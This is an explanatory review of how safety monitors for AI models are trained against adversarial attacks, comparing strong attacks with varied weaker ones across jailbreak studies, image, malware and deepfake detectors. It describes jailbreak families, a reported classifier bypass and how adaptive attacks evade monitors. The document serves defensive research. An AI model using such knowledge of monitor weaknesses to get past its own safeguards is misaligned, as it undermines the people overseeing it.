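# Training safety monitors on the strongest attacks or on a variety of weaker ones

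## What a safety monitor learns from attacks

A safety monitor is a classifier or a second AI model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for harm and flags those that score above a threshold. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use monitors to keep people from getting help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on every user request to its model Claude Fable 5.2, and a less capable model may answer most of the requests the classifiers block.

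An attacker is a person, a language model, or a search program that writes inputs to get past a safety monitor. Developers respond by first attacking their own systems (red-teaming), then training on the inputs that caused failures, with the correct labels attached (adversarial training). Collecting attacks takes time and money, so developers have to decide which ones to collect. They can train the monitor on attacks from the most capable attackers available or on a varied set of weaker ones. Either way, the goal is broad robustness, which means few failures on attacks unlike those in the training data, with a tolerable number of false alarms.

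### Labels, scores and thresholds

A text monitor reads the words that go into and come out of a model. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the company Reflection AI trained to detect hacking misuse of its model Beam, and the training steps are typical.

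Before training, the team splits recorded conversations into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation, and a language model labels each chunk harmful (y = 1) or safe (y = 0). The training used over a million labelled chunks, many of them from an automated red-teamer. Even when the attacker's aim is harmful, some chunks in the conversation may be labelled safe, such as a refusal.

For each token (a word or part of one) the probe then computes a number s, which the logistic function σ converts to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

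loss = −y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))

The slope of this loss with respect to s is σ(s) − y. An attack that already scores 0.99 therefore gives a slope of magnitude 0.01 and barely changes the probe, while an attack that scores 0.05 gives a slope of magnitude 0.95. This is the simplest argument for training on strong attacks, since a monitor learns most from the examples it gets wrong. But the formula doesn't determine whether the monitor learns to recognize the harmful intent in those examples or only the look of the disguise. *DARWIN* (2026) addresses this by disguising harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the monitor in training cannot treat odd formatting as a sign of malice.

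Setting the threshold τ is the last step. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a quantile of the monitor's scores on a set of harmless prompts, chosen so that a share α of the prompts score above it. The monitor flags any input x whose score s(x) exceeds τ. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the detection rate for an attack family (attacks that share a strategy or a generating method) is the share of that family it flags. Lowering τ raises both rates.

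The choice of τ depends on which mistakes matter more. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two ways to set it. One is to pick the value that best balances the two kinds of error. The other is to use the lowest score of any known harmful example, which misses no harmful examples in the data at hand but may flag many harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues let the probe flag up to 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless conversations, and it then detects 93.1 percent of harmful chunks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic monitors, most of them set to flag 0.1 percent of a collection of real chatbot conversations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tests LlamaGuard monitors at the permissive extreme, which passed 97 to 99 percent of harmless prompts but caught between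 4.5 and 21.8 percent of harmful ones.

New training data can shift this trade-off in either direction. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier now blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it on new data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 85 percent fewer biology requests are diverted and that the classifier still generally triggers on dangerous ones.

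### Monitors and models trained to refuse

Developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) distinguishes this built-in alignment from a separate guard model that screens inputs and outputs. The distinction matters because much of the research on attacks concerns models trained to refuse rather than guard models. For example, OpenAI built an automated attacker and used its attacks to harden GPT-5.6 itself, as described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

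Such results may not carry over to monitors. A monitor produces a score, and its operator can change the threshold without retraining anything. A model trained to refuse has no such threshold, and it has to stay useful while it learns to refuse. An attack on that model has to change its behavior, whereas an attack on a monitored system has to look harmless to the monitor while still getting a useful answer from the model. An attack that works well on the model may therefore be easy for the monitor to detect.

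### Three meanings of "most capable"

"The most capable attacks" can mean attacks that a more capable model wrote, attacks that succeed more often against the current monitor, or attacks that cause more serious harm. These properties often occur together, but a set of attacks can rank high on one and low on another.

There is good evidence that more capable models write more successful attacks, at least against models trained to refuse harmful requests. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets with four methods, in more than 600 pairings. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Against any one target, though, success depended most on the capability gap between attacker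 and target, and it fell quickly once the target was more capable. Strong attacks can also be produced without a capable author. Panfilov and colleagues note that algorithms that search for effective text using a model's internals typically beat attacks written by language models.

An attack's strength depends on the monitor it faces. Tehabsim and colleagues tested monitors on twelve published families of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). One family, SAA, appends an optimised suffix to a request. On the model Llama-3, with thresholds aimed at a 5 percent false-positive rate, a detector called MTK that reads activations caught 0.2 percent of SAA attacks, while a crude filter for improbable text caught all of them.

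An attack's measured success also depends on how the answers are graded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating an unchanged request appeared to work 100 percent of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50 percent of the time when a language model graded the answers. Changing the procedure moved the same family of attacks from the top of the ranking to the bottom. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7 percent of the time and encoding tricks less than 15 percent. A ranking like this applies to the particular systems tested and the grader used.

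Seriousness is harder to measure. A jailbreak can get the model to cooperate and still yield a poor answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most earlier automated graders gave high marks to responses from models that were willing to help but unable to, and *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) therefore measures an attack's success rate separately from the correctness of the resulting answers. The loss of quality is not inevitable, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a technique that causes almost none. A draft scale from Anthropic grades a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easy it is to find. If a jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the other criteria are not scored. The Amazon bypass got past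 the classifier, but Anthropic, which was judging its own product, called the flaw minor because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

Attack strength here means both how often an attacker's inputs succeed against a given defence and how serious the resulting failures are. Knowing who or what wrote an attack can at best help predict its strength.

Attack variety is the number of distinct strategies in a set of attacks and how evenly the set covers them. The number of prompts is a poor measure of variety. The published SAA prompts, for example, share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. Counting attack families is not straightforward either. Three of the twelve families in Tehabsim and colleagues use the same persuasion method with different generating models, while *SoK* (2025) sorts existing jailbreaks into five broad categories. A set of attacks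 can in principle be both strong and varied, but automated attackers have tended to fall short on one or the other. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes them as often repeating known strategies or producing new ones that fail.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Two monitors have the same design and false-positive rate, and each trains on 1,000 attacks. Monitor A gets all its attacks from the strongest of four families, while Monitor B gets 250 from each family. The table gives the percentage of new attacks each monitor catches.

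| Attack family | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest | 99 | 90 |
| Second | 60 | 85 |
| Third | 40 | 85 |
| Fourth | 50 | 80 |
| Average | about 62 | 85 |
| Worst case | 40 | 80 |

If attackers use only the strongest family, A misses 1 attack in 100, while B misses 10. B does better on average across the four families and in the worst case. If the other three families make up equal shares of the remaining attacks, A catches more attacks overall only when the strongest family accounts for more than about 79 percent of the total.

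Attackers who can choose will use the family of attacks that gets through most often, rather than keep to a fixed mix. That is the third family against A, where 60 percent of attempts get through, and the fourth against B, where 20 percent do.

A monitor that misses more attacks can still be the better one if the attacks it misses do less damage. Suppose 100 attacks arrive from each family. Monitor A lets through 1 from the strongest family and 150 from the rest, while monitor B lets through 10 and 50. A is better if one successful attack from the strongest family does more damage than about eleven from the others.

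Tehabsim and colleagues came close to testing this with real data. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. The team replaced 200 of the harmful prompts with 200 SAA-style ones and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Vicuna, SAA detection rose from 1.1 to 100 percent and the average for the others fell from 56.3 to 49.2. Swapping in ordinary harmful prompts instead changed little on either model. These losses were much smaller than in the invented table, and the average over all twelve families rose by two or three points. On a third model, Mistral, the SAA swap lowered detection of SAA itself from 43.8 to 32.4 percent, and the average for the others from 47.2 to 9.5. MTK works by comparison with stored examples,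 so a monitor with learned weights might respond differently. Still, the experiment shows that adding examples of one family can reduce detection of others, by an amount that is hard to predict.

### What a fair test needs

For a fair comparison, both monitors should have the same design and train on the same number of attacks and the same harmless examples. If one monitor gets more data, an improvement due to the extra data can be mistaken for an effect of the attacks' strength or variety.

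Comparing the two monitors also requires test attacks from families that neither was trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 collections of prompts and measured the AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On the model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a collection left out of training. The gap is partly because collections are easy to tell apart by format, so a probe can rely on format as a shortcut. Young found that the monitor Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 percent of published prompts correctly, but only 33.8 percent of 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts posed as research or business requests, so some of that drop may be because they were harder as well as unfamiliar.

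Held-out attacks are still fixed in advance, while real attackers adjust. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks, which are tuned to the particular defence they face. Alfano and colleagues replayed adaptive attacks on Beam and counted an attack as blocked if their probe flagged it, which cut the estimated attack success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But those attacks were aimed at Beam, and the attackers had no chance to work around the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would stop attacks tuned to it.

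Finally, both monitors must run at the same false-positive rate, measured on the kind of traffic they will handle in use. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5 percent false positives on curated prompts, it flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Even small differences in the false-positive rate matter. On Llama-2, as that rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent, detection of SAA rose from 11.4 to 100 percent, with no change in the data used to build the monitor.

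## Worst-case training and attacks outside the training set

The argument for training on the strongest attacks comes from robust optimization, the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst conditions within stated limits. Machine learning researchers developed this argument mostly on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly changing an image's pixels. Images suit this work because the changes an attacker may make are easy to specify exactly. Between 2017 and 2020, this research produced the main arguments for training on strong attacks and showed several ways such training can fail. In 2026, two groups compared strong and varied attacks on malware and deepfake detectors, which are closer to safety monitors because they also score inputs and flag what someone is trying to get past them.

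### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. The developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong. δ is a change to the image, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep this worst loss low on average. In these experiments, S contains every change that changes no pixel's value by more than a small amount ε, which researchers call an ℓ∞ limit.

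For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε was 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For each batch, the program first gives every image a random change within this limit. It then works out which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, moves every pixel 2 units that way, and brings any pixel that has moved more than 8 units back to the limit. After seven such steps, it updates the network as in ordinary training, using the altered images and their correct labels. This search for the worst image is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

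For smooth functions, updating on the worst image lowers the whole objective. This follows from Danskin's theorem, which shows that a small step that lowers the loss at the worst point also lowers the maximum loss. Real networks are not perfectly smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The argument for training on the strongest attacks then follows from the definition of a maximum. If the loss on the worst change in S is below some level, the loss on every other change in S is below it too. A classifier that withstands the worst attack in S on an image therefore withstands every other attack in S on that image, including ones nobody has invented yet. Taken at face value, this means the worst attack on each image is enough for training, and a variety of attacks adds nothing.

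### Conditions for the guarantee

The search has to find the attack with the highest loss, or one close to it. A low loss on the attacks it finds may only mean that it missed stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD's search by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that a few isolated images with much higher loss could exist.

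The classifier also needs enough capacity. On handwritten digits, small networks trained against PGD assigned the same class to every image, even though they could learn the task from ordinary images. Larger networks did better, but not well enough for a strong guarantee. The best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly but only 45.8 percent under a 20-step PGD attack, so more than half the attacks inside S still worked. Training against PGD also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2 percent for the same design with ordinary training.

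The hardest condition for safety monitors to meet is that S must contain the attacks that matter. For a monitor that reads text, S would have to include every way to phrase, disguise or split up a harmful request that still gets the attacker a useful answer. Nobody can list all of these, and there is no known way to search them all. A developer who trains on the strongest attacks available is taking the maximum over a much smaller set, the attacks a particular attacker happened to produce, and the guarantee does not cover attacks outside that set.

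### Weak attacks as training data

Before PGD, developers often used a less compute-intensive attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step instead of several small ones. Mądry and colleagues found that, with a large ε, networks trained on FGSM attacks had no resistance to PGD. They attributed this to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognize without becoming robust in general.

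Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) studied this failure on CIFAR-10 in *Fast is better than free* and found that the attack's weakness mattered less than people had thought. A network trained with FGSM starting from the unaltered image classified 0 percent of PGD-attacked images correctly. Starting FGSM from a random point within the allowed set raised this to 44.0 percent, and also taking a slightly larger step raised it to 46.1 percent.

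A network can be fairly robust and then suddenly lose all its resistance to PGD, within a couple of passes through the training data, while still resisting FGSM. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. One likely cause is a lack of variety in the training attacks. Starting from an unaltered image, FGSM changes each pixel by exactly ε in either direction or not at all, so the network never trains on changes of intermediate size. PGD's successful attacks on collapsed networks tended to use these intermediate changes. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a related mechanism called gradient masking, in which the network's gradient stops pointing towards harmful alterations. This defeats a one-step attack, but the harmful alterations still exist.

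An experiment on handwritten digits tested the effects of step length and the spread of starting points separately. An earlier version of randomized FGSM used a restricted set of starting points and a half-length step. Networks trained on it averaged 34.6 percent accuracy under attack over ten runs, with very large differences between runs. Spreading the starting points evenly over the allowed set raised the average to 72.9 percent. Lengthening only the step gave 26.5 percent. Making both changes gave 86.2 percent, with little difference between runs.

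Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders don't need strong attackers during training, as long as the training examples span the whole allowed set. Their own results suggest a weaker conclusion, that well-spread weak attacks provide most of the robustness in much less time, but strong ones still provide somewhat more. With the same techniques for speeding up training, PGD, the stronger attack, gave 50.7 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. That was about five points more than the best version of FGSM, the weaker attack, but training took 69 minutes instead of 12.

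Later research repeatedly tried variety as a remedy. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several methods that diversify the training examples, for instance by learning where each attack should start, and others that work differently, such as by keeping gradients consistent between clean and attacked images. *SORA* (2026) still treats catastrophic overfitting as a limitation of FGSM training. A text monitor trained on weak attacks from one template could fail similarly, though probably by learning the format, as Fomin's probes did, rather than by masking its gradient.

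### Conflicts between kinds of attack

Within one allowed set, then, strength and coverage both help. The effect is less clear when attackers can make different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, for some data, robustness to one kind of attack rules out robustness to another.

The proof uses an invented dataset with two classes, +1 and −1. One feature matches the class most of the time. Each of the other d features is only faintly related to the class, averaging a small number η for class +1 and −η for class −1, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Together, these faint features are very informative. For example, if there are 10,000 of them and η is 0.02, their sum averages 200 for class +1 and −200 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98 percent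 of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature slightly. Moving each faint feature by 0.04 shifts their sum by 400, which makes a positive example look like a typical negative one, but the same change barely affects the single strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker has a limit on the total change across all features. With a limit of 2, it can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the faint features by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore vulnerable to the ℓ1 attacker, and one that relies on the faint features is vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attacker. Tramèr and Boneh showed that in this setting every classifier has an error rate of at least 50 percent averaged over the two attacks, the same as always guessing one class.

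Results on real data are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks correctly classified 71.0 percent of images under those attacks, but 16.4 percent when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for each image. A network trained only on ℓ1 attacks scored 53.1 percent when the attacker had the same choice. Training on both kinds of attack did better than training on either alone.

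Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of combining two kinds of attack in training, in one of the earliest direct comparisons of strength with variety. The "max" version generates both attacks on each image and trains only on the one with the higher loss, while the "avg" version trains on both. Against an attacker who could choose either kind, "max" scored 61.1 percent and "avg" 59.4. When the two attacks were ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts of the image, the scores were 65.7 and 65.2. With 1,000 test images, gaps this small could be chance. The "max" version also needs a varied pool of attacks to choose from, so its small lead doesn't support collecting strong attacks of one kind.

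Training on several kinds of attack did not protect the network from combinations of them. When the attacker could blend a weaker rotation with a weaker ℓ∞ change, accuracy fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8 to 62.6 percent on handwritten digits. A strong attack can also become weak when the defence changes. Digit classifiers trained on three kinds of gradient-based attack seemed to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradients cut accuracy to about 50 percent, because the networks had learned to mask their gradients for two of the three kinds.

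More recent figures suggest that the conflict depends partly on the model and the training method. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared training on ℓ∞ attacks alone with training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. (An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of a change, measured as a straight-line distance.) On a smaller network, the mixture raised accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 57.0 to 61.3 percent but lowered it under ℓ∞ attack from 44.4 to 39.5 percent. On a larger network, it raised ℓ2 accuracy from 54.0 to 63.0 percent and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by only half a point. The larger network also lost less ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

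Wang and colleagues' own method trains a separate copy of the network on each kind of attack and regularly averages the copies' parameters. On the larger network it reached 53.3 percent under ℓ∞ attack and 68.1 percent under ℓ2 attack, better than the simple mixture on both. The method also averages parameters over time, which may account for part of the gain. Still, it shows that a varied training set may give poor results because of how the attacks were combined.

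### When harder attacks hurt

An attacker can make an image attack stronger by searching harder within the same allowed set, as PGD does compared with FGSM, or by enlarging the set by raising ε. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of raising ε on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained 48 networks against eight attacks at various strengths. They tested the networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks against six other kinds, including simulated fog and snow, warping, and changes to how the image is compressed.

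Each network's score is its accuracy under an attack, as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by networks trained on that attack. The table gives results for ℓ∞ training. The last column is the average score over the six attacks the network was not trained on.

| ε in training | Accuracy on clean images | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Score on unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
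| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a point, stronger training attacks improved robustness to every kind of attack. Beyond ε = 4, the network kept improving against ℓ∞ attacks for a while, but its robustness to the others stalled and then fell. A developer who tested only on ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen one of the two strongest settings and lost a good deal of robustness to other attacks. The pattern was milder when the network was trained on ℓ2 attacks. Its score on unseen attacks rose to 50.7 and then levelled off, so the kind of training attack mattered as well as its strength. Kang and colleagues also found that training against more kinds of attack did not easily improve on the best ℓ2 result.

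Overfitting may be part of the explanation. In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described robust overfitting, in which networks late in adversarial training keep getting better at resisting attacks on the training images but get worse at resisting the same kind of attack on new images. Stopping training early avoids much of this decline. Chen Liu and colleagues later traced the problem to the hardest training examples, which a network tends to fit in ways that don't generalize. Labelling errors can also make examples look hard, but these examples were correctly labelled. Tramèr and Boneh saw a similar gap with varied attacks. Their CIFAR-10 networks resisted every attack on the training images but only about 60 to 65 percent of attacks on new ones.

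Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses gentler attacks. It stops the search soon after an attack starts to succeed, so the network trains on images that only just fool it. Wang and colleagues retested the method on CIFAR-10. Compared with standard PGD training, it raised the smaller network's accuracy on clean images from 84.3 to 87.7 percent but lowered its accuracy under the strongest ℓ∞ test from 44.4 to 43.1 percent. The larger network had a similar tradeoff. A monitor could still benefit overall, since fewer false alarms would allow a lower threshold for flagging inputs, but these experiments can't show whether that benefit would outweigh the lost robustness.

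### Attacks made on other models

Variety can also come from the models that the attacks target. In ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, a network trains partly on attacks made against other, already trained networks. The method is an early case for variety, and it should work because a network that masks its own gradient doesn't weaken attacks made against other networks. It mainly helped against attackers who can't see inside the network. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that it was not an effective defence against attackers who can, because PGD still reliably finds changes that fool the network.

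How well a defence holds up against attacks made on other models depends heavily on which models those are. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made attacks on four small image classifiers and tested them on eight larger ones, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. The adversarially trained targets classified 48.1 percent of images correctly when the attacks came from ordinary models, but only 13.2 percent when they came from other adversarially trained models. Ordinary targets were also less accurate against attacks from adversarially trained models (26.6 percent) than against attacks from ordinary ones (32.9 percent). A defence that looks robust against attacks made on undefended models may therefore be much weaker against attacks made on defended ones. Awad and colleagues did not train on these attacks, so it is still unknown whether they make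 better training data.

### Malware detectors

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison on detectors for malicious Android apps. A modified app still has to run and do its harm, so the attacker picks from a fixed list of changes that leave the malicious behaviour intact. Every attacker had the same list, so differences in the results come from how the attackers chose from it.

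McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors with each of two attackers, which they chose as the strongest of their types. REPLICANT learns a general strategy for evading detectors through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. APG works on one app at a time and always picks the modification that looks most effective. In each of 15 rounds, the attacker, with full access to the detector, produced apps that evaded it, and the detector then trained on them. REPLICANT supplied evasive apps from throughout its own learning, including early and clumsy attempts, which gave the detector many variants of each app.

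The table gives the share of malware that went undetected after hardening, averaged over the seven detectors and ten repetitions. The test malware came from the two years after the detectors' training data.

| Hardened with | Attacked by REPLICANT | Attacked by APG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| APG | 62.4 | 35.6 |

Detectors hardened with REPLICANT had never faced APG, yet they resisted it better than detectors hardened with APG itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to REPLICANT's wider coverage. REPLICANT explores many sequences of modifications, while APG makes the same choices each time and so concentrates on a small part of the available ones.

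But REPLICANT was also the stronger attacker. In a separate test on unhardened detectors, where neither attacker could see inside the target, REPLICANT got 96.6 percent of malware through and APG got 77.7 percent. REPLICANT may also have supplied more training data, since McFadden and colleagues doubled its learning budget every five rounds so that it would keep producing new evasive apps. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether coverage, attack strength or the amount of training data made the difference.

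The attackers had been equally successful against two simple linear detectors before hardening. After hardening with APG, REPLICANT still got 99.9 percent of malware past one and 48.4 percent past the other, compared with 9.8 and 8.9 percent after hardening with REPLICANT. Strength can't easily explain the difference, so these two cases give some support to coverage.

The results for the other five detectors fit the attack-strength explanation about as well. Against two neural networks, APG had been nearly as successful as REPLICANT, and hardening with APG worked nearly as well as hardening with REPLICANT. REPLICANT got 12.1 and 25.7 percent of its malware past the networks hardened with APG, compared with 7.2 and 18.2 percent past those hardened with REPLICANT. Against the remaining three detectors, APG had been much weaker, and after hardening with APG they let through 77 to 87 percent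 of REPLICANT's malware. This evidence is indirect, because the earlier success rates come from a different setting and average over three ways of describing an app to the detector. A cleaner test would compare two attackers of equal strength, one repetitive and one wide-ranging, with the same number of examples from each.

In the first month of testing, hardening with REPLICANT also reduced performance in ordinary use more than hardening with APG did. The average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with REPLICANT and to 77.3 with APG. One of the linear detectors dropped from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, as apps changed, both kinds of hardened detector did slightly better than the originals. These scores don't compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate.

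To test attacks from outside the training set, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using half the list of modifications, then gave the attackers back the other half in steps. With the original half, REPLICANT got 8.7 percent of malware past the detectors it had hardened. With the full list, it got 91.3 percent through. For detectors hardened with APG, the share rose from 49.5 to 96.1 percent. Hardening with REPLICANT was better at every step, but by the end the difference was under five points and neither defence was much use. The wide variety of attacks REPLICANT had found in the first half of the list gave little protection against the second half. In practice, the worst-case guarantee did not extend to modifications left out of training, whether the training set was varied or narrow.

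Ordinary updates can also undo hardening. When the team retrained hardened detectors each month on 400 newly labelled apps to keep up with changes in software, the REPLICANT attacker's success rate rose from 0.1 to 19.4 percent. Adding newly generated attacks to each update kept the rate at 0.6 percent, with no loss in ordinary performance. The attacker in this test did not adapt to the updates, so a real one would probably do better.

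### Deepfake detectors

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, controlled the amount of data more carefully. They trained five detectors to tell real images of faces from fakes. Every adversarial training set was 80 percent ordinary images and 20 percent attacked ones. Sets with several attacks divided the 20 percent equally among them, so they had fewer examples of each attack.

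The attacks were PGD, FGSM and FPBA. FPBA was designed for use against deepfake detectors and alters both the pixels and the frequency patterns of an image. PGD was the strongest of the three. With full access to detectors that had no adversarial training, it succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for FPBA and 71.7 percent for FGSM. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the detectors had trained only on other attacks. Figures for training on a single attack are averages across the five detectors.

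| Attack left out of training | No adversarial training | Trained on one other attack | Trained on both other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 99.6 | 50.6 (FGSM), 52.3 (FPBA) | 29.7 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 29.5 (PGD), 43.4 (FGSM) | 35.7 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 31.1 (PGD), 32.1 (FPBA) | 29.7 |

Training on two weaker attacks together protected against PGD far better than training on either alone, with no more data. This is good evidence that a varied set of weaker attacks can prepare a detector for a stronger one it has never seen. But PGD was the best single attack to train on, and adding a weaker attack to it helped little or not at all. Against FPBA, training on PGD alone worked better than training on PGD and FGSM together, perhaps because the mixture contained half as many PGD examples. Variety therefore helped most when the strongest attack was not available for training. These results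 are averages, and individual detectors differed widely. PGD succeeded 7.9 percent of the time against one detector trained on FGSM and 72.0 percent of the time against another.

Serrano and colleagues also varied the models used to make the training attacks, much as in ensemble adversarial training. They tested against an attacker who had no access to the target detector and made the attacks on a different one. The average success rate across all three attacks was 68.7 percent with no adversarial training and 34.2 percent after training on PGD attacks made on the detector's own design. Training on all three attacks lowered it to 20.1 percent. Training on only PGD attacks, but made on several detectors, lowered it to 14.4 percent, and combining both kinds of variety lowered it to 6.2 percent. So varying the source of one strong attack helped more than adding two weaker attacks. However, all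 the test attacks resembled ones in the most varied training set, so the 6.2 percent figure doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar attacks.

Most of these gains disappeared when the test images came from a different collection, with fakes made by another face-swapping method. Without adversarial training, attacks succeeded 53.0 percent of the time when the attacker used the same detector design as the target and 55.8 percent when the designs differed. After training on the most varied set, the figures were 57.3 and 57.0 percent. Serrano and colleagues describe this as a modest reduction, but both figures are slightly higher than those without adversarial training. Training on PGD alone gave 58.4 and 59.9 percent. Only the training sets that used FPBA alone, the attack designed for deepfake detectors, lowered the success rate in both cases, by no more than seven percentage points.

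Attacks left out of training succeeded even more often on the new collection. FPBA succeeded 45.5 percent of the time against detectors without adversarial training, and 64.1 percent against detectors of the same design trained on PGD and FGSM. The other two attacks also became more successful when training left them out. Some of these successes are probably ordinary mistakes, because the detectors were already less accurate on the new images and the measure counts any attacked image that a detector gets wrong. But adversarial training made the detectors slightly better on unattacked images from the new collection, so the extra errors seem to come from the attacks.

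## Hard-example mining and its failure modes

Adversarial training makes new inputs that cause a model to fail. If a developer already has a large pool of labelled examples, it takes less work to train on the ones the current model gets most wrong, which is called hard-example mining. When the pool contains attacks, mining picks the ones that work best against the current monitor, so it favours strength over variety. Researchers in image recognition and search have used the method for decades, and several found that training on the very hardest examples can make a model worse.

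### The mining algorithm

For a safety monitor, mining works like this:

1. Train the monitor on a random sample from the pool.
2. Use it to score every example in the pool.
3. Compute each example's loss from its score and label, and keep the examples with the highest loss.
4. Retrain the monitor on those examples, with or without the earlier ones.
5. Repeat until few new hard examples turn up.

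Hard-example mining saves effort because the slope of the logistic loss, σ(s) − y, is close to zero for examples the monitor already classifies correctly with confidence. For a harmless text (y = 0), the slope is the score. Suppose a pool has a million harmless texts, of which 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.001. The slopes of the 1,000 hard texts add up to 900, and those of the 999,000 easy texts to 999. Training on the hard texts alone keeps almost half the total with a thousandth of the examples, though the monitor still has to score the whole pool to find them. But the easy texts matter as a group, because dropping them all loses more than half the total.

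Hard-example mining became standard in object detection, where a program checks many regions of an image for an object such as a car. Background regions can outnumber objects by 100,000 to one. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the method to Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio, who trained face detectors in the mid-1990s by repeatedly adding to the training set background regions that the detector had mistaken for faces.

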